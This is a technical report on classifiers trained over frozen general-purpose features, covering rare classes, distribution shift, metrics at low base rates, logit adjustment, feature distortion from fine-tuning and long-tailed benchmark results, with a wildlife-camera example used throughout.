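# Classifiers on frozen general-purpose features: rare classes under distribution shift

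## Frozen features, retrained classifiers and rare classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into animal species or messages into harmful and harmless. A common way to build one is to take a large neural network already trained on broad data, keep its weights fixed, and train only a small classifier on the numbers it outputs. This takes little computation and is often accurate. Accuracy is harder to achieve when a category has very few training examples, and harder still when the data change after training. A filter for harmful content faces both problems, because harmful messages are rare and the topics and wording of the text it checks keep changing.

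Suppose a wildlife agency wants to sort pictures from automatic cameras into 100 species, and has thousands of pictures of deer but only fifteen of the ocelot, a small spotted cat. An encoder, or feature extractor, turns each picture into a feature vector z, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors, though no single number has to represent "spotted coat". The agency might use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP is a general-purpose encoder, meaning that it was trained on broad data for no single task. If the agency doesn't change CLIP's weights, the vectors are frozen features.

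The classifier head then turns the vector into one score per species. It is usually linear:

scores = Wz + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row per species, and b holds one extra number per species. To score "ocelot", the head multiplies each of the 512 features by its ocelot weight, adds up the products and adds the ocelot's entry in b. It predicts the species with the highest score. The border between ocelot and house cat is the flat surface in feature space where their scores are equal. Retraining a linear head can only tilt this surface by changing the weights or slide it by changing b. If the encoder gives an ocelot and a house cat the same vector, every head gives them the same scores, so retraining the head cannot separate them.

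A linear probe is a linear head on frozen features. An activation probe is a small classifier whose features are the internal activations of a language model. Some AI companies use activation probes to detect harmful requests to their assistants. Classifier retraining means training a new head while the encoder stays fixed, usually on equal numbers of samples from each class. Full fine-tuning updates the head and every weight of the encoder, while lightweight fine-tuning updates a small share of the encoder's weights or some small added modules.

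The most obvious reason to freeze the encoder is that training only the head takes far less computation. With 100 species and 512 features, the head has 51,300 adjustable numbers, against tens of millions or more in a typical encoder. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports useful gains from retraining only the last layer of large image models, which took minutes on a single graphics processor. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, add that shared encoders would let academic groups work with larger networks than they could train themselves. A second reason is that labels are scarce. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, describe hospital datasets as small, expensive to annotate and badly imbalanced, with only a small fraction of scans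 showing disease. A third reason is that one encoder can serve many tasks. The agency can store each picture's vector once and train separate heads on it for species, time of day and poachers.

The saving depends on general-purpose features containing the information the task needs, and sometimes they don't. Phuntsho and colleagues report that SAM, a general model for outlining objects in images, does poorly on the pancreas and the spine until developers fine-tune it on expert-labelled scans.

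*Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for datasets in which a few classes have many examples and the rest have only a few. It measures the skew by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The ratio is 256 in ImageNet-LT, a widely used long-tailed benchmark, and 500 in iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs. The standard image benchmarks count a class as rare, or a tail class, when it has fewer than 20 training examples, as the ocelot does. Zhang and colleagues point to two difficulties with such data. The network becomes biased towards the large classes, and the small classes have too few examples to learn from. A better head might correct the bias, which is the idea behind training the encoder and the head separately, but it would still have too few ocelot pictures to learn from.

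### What can change after training

Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, while the examples within each class stay the same. It happens, for example, if ocelots become twice as common in the forest but look the same to the camera as before. A team can also create a very large prior shift by design, such as by training a harmful-content filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages and then running it where one message in a thousand is harmful.

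In domain shift, the examples within a class look different. When the agency puts a camera at a new site, with new vegetation and a new viewing angle, the ocelots in its pictures no longer resemble the fifteen in the training set. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with everyday changes like these, including 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 cameras and tissue slides from five hospitals. They treat the data as a mixture of domains (cameras, hospitals, regions), each with its own distribution. In the domain-shift case, none of the test domains occur in the training data.

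Subpopulation shift keeps the same domains or groups but changes their proportions, so a group that was rare in training becomes more common in use. Koh and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies land use from satellite pictures and is right on 55.3% of pictures from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa. If its workload changes from mostly American pictures to African ones, its accuracy will fall, even though the pictures from each region are the same kind as before. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which here is 32.8%. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. In a set of celebrity portraits that *Mind the GAP* (2024) uses as an example, blond men make up 1% of the data, so a hair-colour classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

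These types of shift mix in practice, and their names vary between papers. *Change is Hard* (2023) counts class imbalance as one of four kinds of subpopulation shift, while *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for what this report calls prior shift. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check what changed between training and test.

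In a fourth case, the data stay the same but the encoder changes. For example, a supplier may retire a text-embedding model and offer a newer one. Every message then gets a different vector, possibly of a different length, and the old W and b no longer work, so retraining the head is unavoidable. The new features may not keep the details that the rare class depended on, since a newer encoder can be better on average and still worse for that class.

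### Is the information missing, or is the head badly placed?

A classifier on frozen features can fail on new data for two reasons. The encoder may have dropped the details that distinguish the rare class, in which case only a different encoder will help. Or the feature vector may still contain those details, but the head, fitted to the old data, puts its decision boundary in the wrong place. Retraining the head, which takes little compute, may then be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe almost the same two possibilities, and note that the usual practice of training a whole network and scoring it on new data cannot distinguish them because it measures the encoder and head together.

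A simple test can help show whether the features lack the necessary information or the old head fails to use it. The encoder stays frozen throughout. Comparing the old head's scores on old and new data gives the size of the failure. A fresh head is then trained on plentiful labelled examples from the new distribution and scored on unseen examples from that distribution. If the error goes away, the features already contained the information, and if it stays, they probably lack it.

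Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* and found both outcomes. They joined handwritten digits to photographs. In the training data, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a plane. In the new data the pairing was random, and the task was to name the photograph. An encoder trained on labels could have fit the training data by using only the digit. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels by giving two altered views of one image similar vectors, were less likely to discard information about the photograph. With the old head, both kinds scored about 51% on the new data, roughly chance level. With a new head, the self-supervised encoders averaged 86.1%, while the label-trained one stayed at 51.5%.

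Shi and colleagues split the old head's drop in accuracy from old data to new data into two parts. Linear head bias is the part that a new head recovers, and shift sensitivity is the part that remains after retraining. On tumour slides from a new hospital, their figures for self-supervised encoders imply a drop of 10.4 points, of which a new head recovers 8.8. On satellite images, the label-trained encoder loses 44.6 points of worst-group accuracy, and a new head recovers only 6.9. The old head therefore accounts for most of the drop on the tumour slides but only a small part of the drop on the satellite images. The new heads were trained on just a tenth of the new data, though, and more labels might have recovered somewhat more.

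Rosenfeld and colleagues got a more hopeful result on standard image benchmarks. They fine-tuned an encoder on several domains, froze it, and retrained only the last layer, using labelled examples from the test domain as well as the training domains. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain. But a last layer trained with the same access on the original pretrained features, without fine-tuning, did not reliably perform well. The wildlife agency also uses pretrained features without fine-tuning, so the more hopeful result does not carry over to it.

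Newer work outside image recognition also reports badly placed heads. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the better probes fell from 0.63 on familiar short-answer data to 0.32 when its training data came from a single dataset for a different task. Linear probes trained and tested within each distribution still worked well, so the model's features still contained the information. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the three-way comparison on robot-control models. For the position of the robot's hand, the transferred probe was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons, and fitting a probe to the new data recovered performance in most cases.

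A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one because the new data may contain less information. If the new camera is out of focus, no encoder can detect the spots. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives an example with a small network whose task was to pool the results of several studies. Under shift, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the most that could be explained from the raw inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about as much of the available range as before, so its lower score did not show that the features were damaged. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same new data, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, is a useful check. If that succeeds where the new head fails, the frozen features are at fault.

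The choice of layer also matters. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the middle layers of image encoders hold up much better under shift than the final layer, so a detail missing from the final layer may still be present in an earlier one. A detail may also be present in a form that a linear boundary cannot separate. The condition that examples be plentiful matters too. A head trained on ten thousand ocelots shows what the features contain, but the agency has only fifteen, and a head trained on so few can fail even when the features are good.

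### Measures that work when positives are rare

Recall for a class is the share of its true members that the classifier finds. The false positive rate is the share of items outside the class that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of all classes, so rare ocelots count as much as common deer. Ordinary accuracy weights each class by its size and can hide a fall in precision when positives become rarer. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 items. A classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate has an accuracy of 0.6 whether 10 or 5 of the items are positive, but its precision is 0.6 with 10 positives and 0.33 with 5.

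This problem is far more severe at realistic rates of harmful items. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 items will include about 100 harmful ones. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of these, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless items. Of its 1,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%.

| Recall | False positive rate | False flags | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
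|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 999 | about 8% | 98.99% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 100 | about 47% | 99.89% | 95.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 999 | about 6% | 98.96% | 79.5% |
| 0% (flags nothing) | 0% | 0 | none | 99.90% | 50.0% |

If a shift in the data cuts recall from 90% to 60%, the filter misses 40 harmful items instead of 10, but accuracy changes by only 0.03 percentage points. The filter that flags nothing has the best accuracy in the table. Balanced accuracy reflects the lost recall, but it barely changes when false alarms fall tenfold, even though that reduction can make an unmanageable queue usable for a team of human reviewers. Prior shift alone can also create false expectations, since the filter in the first row would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful.

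Both recall and the false positive rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. ROC-AUC avoids choosing a threshold by measuring the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5. It doesn't account for how rare harmful items are, and most of its area lies at false positive rates too high for reviewers to handle. For example, a filter that finds 90% of harmful items at a 1% false positive rate has a ROC-AUC of 0.945, if straight lines join that point to the two ends of the curve. A filter that finds only 60% at 1% but 95% at 5% gets 0.96 by the same method. If a shift turned the first filter into the second, ROC-AUC would rise even though recall at a 1% false positive rate had fallen by a third.

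PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, puts more weight on the top of the ranking. A random classifier's PR-AUC is about the share of positives in the data, 0.001 in the example, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 may be good or poor depending on the test set, and values from sets with different base rates are not comparable. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend PR-AUC for imbalanced data, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that it is better in general. They prove that correcting a mistake among high-scoring items raises PR-AUC more than correcting one lower down, so the metric can favour groups in which positives are common. In one of their simulations, with positives at 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting models by PR-AUC made the ranking within the second group worse. Their objection matters most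 for a filter that must also work for a dialect or community where harmful messages are rare. For a filter with a fixed review budget, the most direct measures are recall at the false positive rate the reviewers can handle, broken down by group, and precision at the base rate expected in use.

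## What theory says a retrained classifier can and cannot repair

Of the shifts described so far, a change in class frequencies is the easiest to repair. If the examples within each class look the same as before, a short formula gives the new head without retraining. Repair is harder when the examples themselves change, or when there are too few to fit the head well.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

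Suppose ocelots make up 1% of the agency's training pictures. The agency then puts its cameras in a reserve where half the animals are ocelots, and they look just as they did before. Its head gives each picture a probability of being an ocelot. Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

P(y | z) = P(z | y) × P(y) / P(z)

Here P(y) is the share of class y in the data, also called its prior, and P(z | y) describes how often members of class y have features like z. Prior shift changes P(y) and leaves P(z | y) alone. Writing the rule once for the training data and once for the reserve, then dividing one by the other, cancels P(z | y):

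P_use(y | z) ∝ P_train(y | z) × P_use(y) / P_train(y)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1 across the classes.

Suppose the head gives a picture a 10% chance of being an ocelot, which is odds of 1 to 9. The ratio of ocelots to other animals has gone from 1:99 to 1:1, so the odds rise 99-fold to 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The features already favored an ocelot, and the output was low only because ocelots were rare in the training data.

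In terms of scores, the multiplication becomes an addition:

new score for y = old score for y + log P_use(y) − log P_train(y)

For a linear head, this changes the bias b but not the weights W. The ocelot score rises by log 99, or about 4.6, relative to the score for everything else, so the decision boundary shifts without rotating.

The idea is old, but Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) worked it out for modern networks in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They sought the lowest balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. This amounts to treating all classes as equally common in use, so the correction subtracts log P_train(y) from each class's logit, the score before conversion to a probability. If the model's probabilities are right, no other rule has a lower balanced error. On iNaturalist 2018, the subtraction alone cut an ordinary network's balanced error from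 38.7% to 34.0%.

The same correction can go into training, as the logit-adjusted loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s_y + log π_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k + log π_k) ]

Here s_k is the score for class k, π_k is that class's share of the training data, and y is the correct class. During training, the offsets raise the scores of common classes relative to rare ones, so the classifier must learn to score a rare class above them by a wider margin. After training, the developer drops the offsets and picks the class with the highest s_k. Training a linear head on frozen features is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. For such problems, Menon and colleagues expect training with this loss to give the same solution as subtracting the offsets after ordinary training. In a full network, the two methods can lead to different weights.

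Another method divides each class's scores by the length of its row in W, because rows for common classes often grow longer. Menon and colleagues object that this pattern depends on the optimiser. With Adam, a popular choice, the lengths did not grow with class frequency. Division also can't raise a rare class's negative score above another class's positive score, but adding an offset can.

Correcting for class frequencies does less for a filter with only two classes, where it is equivalent to moving the threshold. The ranking of messages from most to least suspicious doesn't change, so recall at a given false positive rate and ROC-AUC stay the same. The correction does make the output a more accurate probability. If half the messages in the training set are harmful but only one in 1,000 is harmful in use, an uncorrected output of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. With 100 species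 the correction can do more, because it can change which species scores highest.

All of this assumes that the head's outputs are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the pictures given a 10% chance of being ocelots really are ocelots. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. If an overconfident head outputs 1% where 10% would be right, the correction raises it to only 50%. Menon and colleagues therefore allow a multiplier on the offset. On a skewed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best multiplier gave a balanced error of 19.1%, compared with 22.6% for the plain formula. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class shares in the training data with the average share that the model predicts for each class, because the prior a model learns may differ from the one in its data. Applied to a retrained classifier on iNaturalist, this raised accuracy from 71.2%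 to 72.6%. The small gain suggests that the plain class frequencies were already a fair guide there.

### When the rare class looks different in use

The derivation above cancelled P(z | y) because it was the same in training and in use. At a new camera site it may not be, and then the formula needs another factor:

P_use(y | z) ∝ P_train(y | z) × [P_use(y) / P_train(y)] × [P_use(z | y) / P_train(z | y)]

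Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, study the inverse of the last factor, which they write as

ζ(y) = P_train(z | y) / P_use(z | y)

This is a ratio of class-conditional densities that compares how common features like z were among training examples of class y with how common they are among members of that class in use. Logit adjustment treats ζ as 1 for every class. According to Proposition 3.1 of the paper, a model that underestimates how likely an input is under its true class gives a result biased towards the other classes, even if the developer has corrected for class frequencies.

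The same ocelot might instead be photographed from an unfamiliar angle. If the photo's features are 20 times rarer among the training ocelots than among ocelots at the new site, and the angle makes no such difference for the other animals, then ζ is 1/20 for ocelots and 1 for everything else. The head's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:180, an output of about 0.6%. Multiplying by 99 for the change in frequency gives odds of 0.55:1, or about 35%, so the classifier rejects a picture that should get 92%.

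The new angle matters here only if it affects classes differently. If it made every animal's features 20 times rarer, the factor would cancel. But it will probably hurt ocelots, which have fifteen training pictures, more than a class with thousands, because fifteen pictures show so little of the variety in how ocelots can look.

No fixed change to b can supply the missing factor, because the factor varies from picture to picture. Refitting W as well can sometimes supply it. If each class's features are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the new camera shifts the ocelot distribution without changing its shape, then the log of the ratio is a linear function of z, and a new linear head can absorb it exactly. But to fit that head, the agency needs labelled ocelots from the new site, and Shi, Wei and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate a tail class's true distribution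 from so few examples.

Their own concern was a mismatch that arises even without a new camera. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP on long-tailed data, the training pictures of a rare class ended up close to their class's average feature vector, while test pictures of the same class stayed scattered. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) restates the proposition in terms of features instead of images. P(z | y) can differ between training and use even when the photographs come from the same source and look the same, because the encoder has adapted to the pictures it was trained on. A frozen encoder has not adapted to the agency's fifteen ocelots, so their features should not differ systematically from those of the next ocelot. Such adaptation may help explain why full fine-tuning lowered tail-class accuracy in their benchmarks, while fine-tuning a small share of the weights did not.

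The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers could not observe the densities, so they compared how close training and test images lay to their class average. The comparison shows a mismatch and its direction, but it doesn't give the value of ζ or distinguish their explanation from ordinary overfitting to a few examples.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also do harm when training data is plentiful, if the inputs at deployment differ enough from the training inputs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove this for a network with two linear layers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, and the head is a vector v that turns those features into a prediction, v · Bx.

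Each update to the encoder's weights, B, is a combination of the training inputs, so training doesn't change how the encoder handles directions that never occur in the training data. The head adjusts to the new features the encoder produces for familiar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs still produce the old features, which the head no longer fits.

A numerical version of their two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the true rule be y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and let the pretrained encoder output the single feature x₁ + x₂. This feature is perfect because a head of v = 2 gives the right answer for every input. In the training data, however, x₂ is always 0.

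In training, the linear probe's input feature equals x₁ and the target equals 2x₁. The probe learns v = 2, which happens to be right for all inputs. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and the encoder weights together in tiny steps. The encoder's weight on x₁ grows from 1 to about 1.6, and v grows to about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was 0 in every training example. The fine-tuned network therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 1.25 when the correct answer is 2.

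The general theorem says that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the linear probe's error on shifted inputs becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. It holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. The conditions are strict:

- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the loss, and some linear encoder and head fit the truth exactly.
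- The training inputs span only part of the input space. Kumar and colleagues give a rough picture of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that cover 5,000 dimensions.
- The new inputs vary in directions outside that part.
- The pretrained features are neither perfectly aligned with the training directions nor perpendicular to them.
- Fine-tuning starts from a random or zero head.
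- Above all, the pretrained features are good, meaning that B is already close to an encoder that works for both old and new inputs.

The last condition is built into the mathematics. The lower limit on fine-tuning's error has the form

√(error on new inputs) ≥ a × (c − ε)

where ε is the distance between the pretrained encoder and the ideal one. The numbers a and c are positive, and c is larger when the starting head is further from the right one. Once ε exceeds c, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Poor features also reverse the comparison on familiar data. If no head on the frozen features can fit the training data, fine-tuning can improve the features, and Kumar and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, it then has lower error on inputs like those in training.

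The theorem assumes an encoder that already has the right features and shows how fine-tuning can spoil them, so the wildlife agency still doesn't know whether CLIP encodes an ocelot's spots, which is its main uncertainty. The theorem also doesn't involve classes, so its relevance to rare ones is an inference. A few pictures of ocelots cover few of the ways ocelots vary, so more of the images the cameras take later would lie outside the training directions.

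The proof also suggests a remedy, training the head first and then fine-tuning the head and encoder together. In the numerical example, the probe has already brought the training error to zero, so fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove this only for perfect features, but the method also did well in their experiments. In those experiments, plain probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of ten shifted datasets.

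It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The features of shifted pictures moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far. In the linear model, the features of an input wholly outside the training directions would not have moved. Real pictures overlap with the training data in many ways, so some movement is expected, but the clean split in the theorem is at best an approximation.

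### What no head can recover

The case of an ocelot and a house cat with identical vectors extends to whole classes. If the two species have identical feature distributions, any rule that finds 80% of the ocelots also labels 80% of the house cats as ocelots. Its balanced accuracy on the two species is then 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Partial overlap sets a partial limit. For two classes,

best possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

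where TV is the total variation distance between their feature distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a TV of 0.2, no head can exceed 60%. More labels help a head approach this limit, but only other features can raise it.

With few examples, a head may fall far short of the limit even when the features are excellent. Consider the simplest head, which compares a picture with the average feature vector of each class. With 1,024 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each and 10 examples, the estimated average is off by about 0.32 in every dimension. That sounds harmless, but the errors add up:

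typical distance from the true average = √(1,024 / 10) ≈ 10

With 1,000 examples the distance would be about 1.

Whether an error of 10 matters depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose the true averages of a rare and a common class are 4 apart, and the common class has so many examples that its estimated average is practically exact. If both true averages were known, a boundary halfway between them would correctly classify 97.7% of the rare items. The table shows what happens when the rare average is estimated from a few examples.

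| Rare examples | Position of the boundary | Recall for the rare class | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | halfway between the estimated averages | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10 | best position for the same W | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | halfway between the estimated averages | 71% | 0.5% |
| 100 | best position for the same W | 94% | 6% |
| unlimited | halfway between the averages | 97.7% | 2.3% |

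In the first row, the head misses almost every rare item but classifies all ten of its training examples correctly. Those ten examples determined the estimated average, so they share its random errors and score far higher than a new item would. Shifting the boundary recovers most of the lost recall but causes many false alarms, because the noise has also tilted the boundary. Choosing the best position requires labelled rare items that the head hasn't trained on, which a team with ten examples can hardly spare.

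In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) find a similar pattern for linear heads used in practice, logistic regression and support vector machines. In high dimensions, such a head can often separate its training data perfectly because fitting moves examples that would have landed on the wrong side of the boundary, or too near it, out to a fixed distance from it. This does not happen to new examples. In one simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and a rare class at 15%, fitting moved more than half of the rare class's training examples in this way, so that class's training scores were especially misleading. The same pattern appeared with frozen features, both in images processed by the ResNet-18 image network and in film reviews processed by the language model BERT, where only 2% of the reviews belonged to the rare class.

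This is also a reason to distrust the simple frequency correction when there are very few rare examples. A head that separates its training data perfectly can keep enlarging its scores, so a fixed offset of 4.6 matters less and less. Menon and colleagues note that giving the rare class more weight in the loss also has little effect, because a solution with no training error remains the best under any weighting. Lyu and colleagues recommend building class sizes into the margin, so that the boundary sits further from the rare class. In the table's terms, that mostly moves the boundary to a better position, but it can't remove the noise in W.

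The figure of 10 is probably too pessimistic for many real encoders. It assumes equal, independent variation in all 1,024 dimensions, but the error depends on the total variance, and real features often vary mainly along fewer directions. Outside knowledge can also help. CLIP turns text into vectors as well as images, and Shi, Wei and colleagues start each class's row of W from the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of an ocelot", so the head doesn't have to learn the row's direction from fifteen pictures alone. The head can still overfit when the encoder is frozen. On one benchmark, they report that a head on frozen CLIP features was right on 91.7% of its tail-class training pictures but only 67.2% of the test pictures.

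### Minority collapse in the encoder's own training

If the agency trained the whole network on its own imbalanced set of pictures, instead of using an encoder trained elsewhere, the imbalance could damage the features as well as the head. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analyse a drastically simplified version of this problem that ignores how the encoder computes features. They choose each training example's feature vector directly, together with the head, to minimise the training loss under a limit on the average size of both.

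When all classes are the same size, the solution places all the features of each class at a single point, and the class points and the head's rows spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. As the large classes grow, they account for more of the loss, so their rows move apart and the rows of the rare classes move closer together. Beyond a certain ratio of class sizes, the rare classes all have the same row, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then gives the rare classes equal probabilities whatever the input, so it can distinguish an ocelot from a deer but not from any other rare species.

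They prove it only in the limit of an infinite ratio, but in their numerical solutions the collapse already appears at a finite one. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, later derived an exact threshold for a closely related model with two class sizes. In their model, the features of the rare classes merge as well as the rows of the head. A retrained head could separate the classes again if only the rows had merged, but it cannot separate merged features. Hong and Ling also show that the effect of a given ratio fades as the total amount of data grows. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) extends the threshold to each class separately and adds that a very heavy penalty on large weights and features (regularisation) can make all the classes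 collapse, including the common ones.

Fang and colleagues checked the prediction on real networks, using two small image datasets with ten classes each. As predicted, the rows for the rare classes converged as the imbalance increased. When they kept the rare classes at five or six pictures each and added pictures only to the common classes, accuracy on the rare classes had fallen by the time the imbalance ratio reached 1,000. The simplified model still omits an important constraint. Real features depend on the input, so a trained network can't place each picture at an arbitrary point. Hong and Ling cite experiments in which the features within a class collapsed on training data but not on test data.

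Minority collapse comes from training the features and the head together on the skewed dataset, so it need not happen to an encoder trained on other data. If the agency freezes CLIP, the imbalance between deer and ocelots in the agency's data doesn't affect the encoder. It can still distort the head. Training a new head on balanced samples, or with the logit-adjusted loss, can help, within the limits set by fifteen examples. CLIP's own training data may also have contained few ocelots. The theorems don't directly cover that case because CLIP learned from captions and not from a fixed list of classes, so experiments are needed to find out whether its features separate rare species.

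## Benchmark experiments: retraining only the classifier on long-tailed images

Many methods for rare classes change how the whole network trains, so a gain in accuracy could come from the features or from the head. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) separated the two by training an encoder, freezing it, and comparing several heads on the same features. Their results are the main source of the claim that retraining the head substantially improves recognition of rare classes.

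Kang and colleagues used three datasets. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, thinned so that the largest has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5. Places-LT is a similarly thinned set of 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 images each. iNaturalist 2018 covers 8,142 species and is naturally skewed, because people photograph some species far more than others. The test sets are balanced, so overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy. They also report accuracy separately for frequent classes (more than 100 training images), medium ones (20 to 100) and rare ones (fewer than 20).

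### Training the encoder first and the head second

In the first stage, the encoder and a head train together, usually for 90 passes through the data. The developer has to decide how often each class comes up. If class j has n_j images, the chance that the next training image comes from it is

p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q

With q = 1, which is ordinary sampling, the largest class in ImageNet-LT comes up 256 times as often as the smallest. With q = 1/2 it comes up 16 times as often, and with q = 0 all classes come up equally often.

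More balanced sampling helped when Kang and colleagues kept the head from this first stage. The best schedule moved gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT's rare classes from 7.7% to 19.4%. But when they froze the encoder and replaced the head, ordinary sampling had produced the best features overall. They therefore trained the encoder in the ordinary way and tried four replacements for the head:

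- Classifier retraining throws away W and b, starts again from random values, and trains for 10 passes with class-balanced sampling.
- The nearest class mean needs no further training. It averages the feature vectors of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar average.
- Weight normalisation keeps the old head but divides each class's row w_j by its own length raised to a power τ, giving w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ. At τ = 0 nothing changes, and at τ = 1 all rows have the same length.
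- Learned weight scaling also keeps the direction of each row, but learns one multiplier per class with class-balanced sampling. On ImageNet-LT that means 1,000 adjustable numbers, against about two million for a whole new head.

The last two methods rest on a pattern in the old head, whose rows are longer for classes with more images. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trace this to the training loss. For an image of class y it is

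loss = −w_y · z + log Σ_i exp(w_i · z)

The loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further above the others, and it never reaches a minimum. One way to lower it is to lengthen w_y, the correct class's row of classifier weights. Training pushes w_y in that direction much more often for a class with 1,280 images than for a class with 5.

A class's score is the length of w times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them, so changing the length of w moves the boundary. Suppose the deer row is twice as long as the ocelot row and the two are at right angles. A picture's features lie between them, 30° from the ocelot row and 60° from the deer row. Leaving out the length of z, the ocelot score is 0.87 and the deer score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the head predicts a deer. The boundary is 27° from the ocelot row. With τ = 0.5 it moves out to 35°, and the head predicts an ocelot.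 With τ = 1 it is at 45°, halfway between the two rows.

Kang and colleagues measured the row lengths and found that they followed class size. After class-balanced retraining, the lengths were almost even, with slightly longer rows for the rare classes. Menon and colleagues' objection that row lengths need not follow class size under every optimiser therefore doesn't undermine these results.

### How much the new heads recovered

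Each cell in the table gives accuracy on frequent, rare and all classes, in that order. The encoders are standard image networks: ResNeXt-50 for ImageNet-LT, ResNet-152 for Places-LT and, for iNaturalist, ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes over the data.

| Head | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head, trained with the encoder | 65.9 / 7.7 / 44.4 | 45.7 / 8.2 / 30.2 | 75.7 / 61.7 / 65.8 |
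| Classifier retraining | 61.5 / 27.0 / 49.5 | 42.0 / 24.9 / 36.7 | 73.2 / 66.1 / 68.2 |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6 / 28.1 / 47.3 | 40.4 / 27.3 / 36.4 | 61.0 / 63.3 / 63.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 59.1 / 30.7 / 49.4 | 37.8 / 31.8 / 37.9 | 71.1 / 69.3 / 69.3 |
| Learned weight scaling | 60.2 / 30.3 / 49.9 | 40.6 / 28.6 / 37.6 | 71.0 / 68.8 / 69.5 |

On ImageNet-LT, retraining the head more than tripled accuracy on rare classes but lowered it by 4.4 points on frequent ones. The encoder did not change, so its features must have already held information about the rare classes that the old head wasn't using. The new head still misclassifies 73% of rare-class images. On iNaturalist, weight normalisation made accuracy on rare species almost equal to accuracy on frequent ones.

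Nam, Jang and Lee repeated the basic comparison in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations* (2023) and measured the variation between runs. Retraining raised overall accuracy on iNaturalist from 66.5% to 68.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on rare classes was 26.3% after retraining, close to the original figure.

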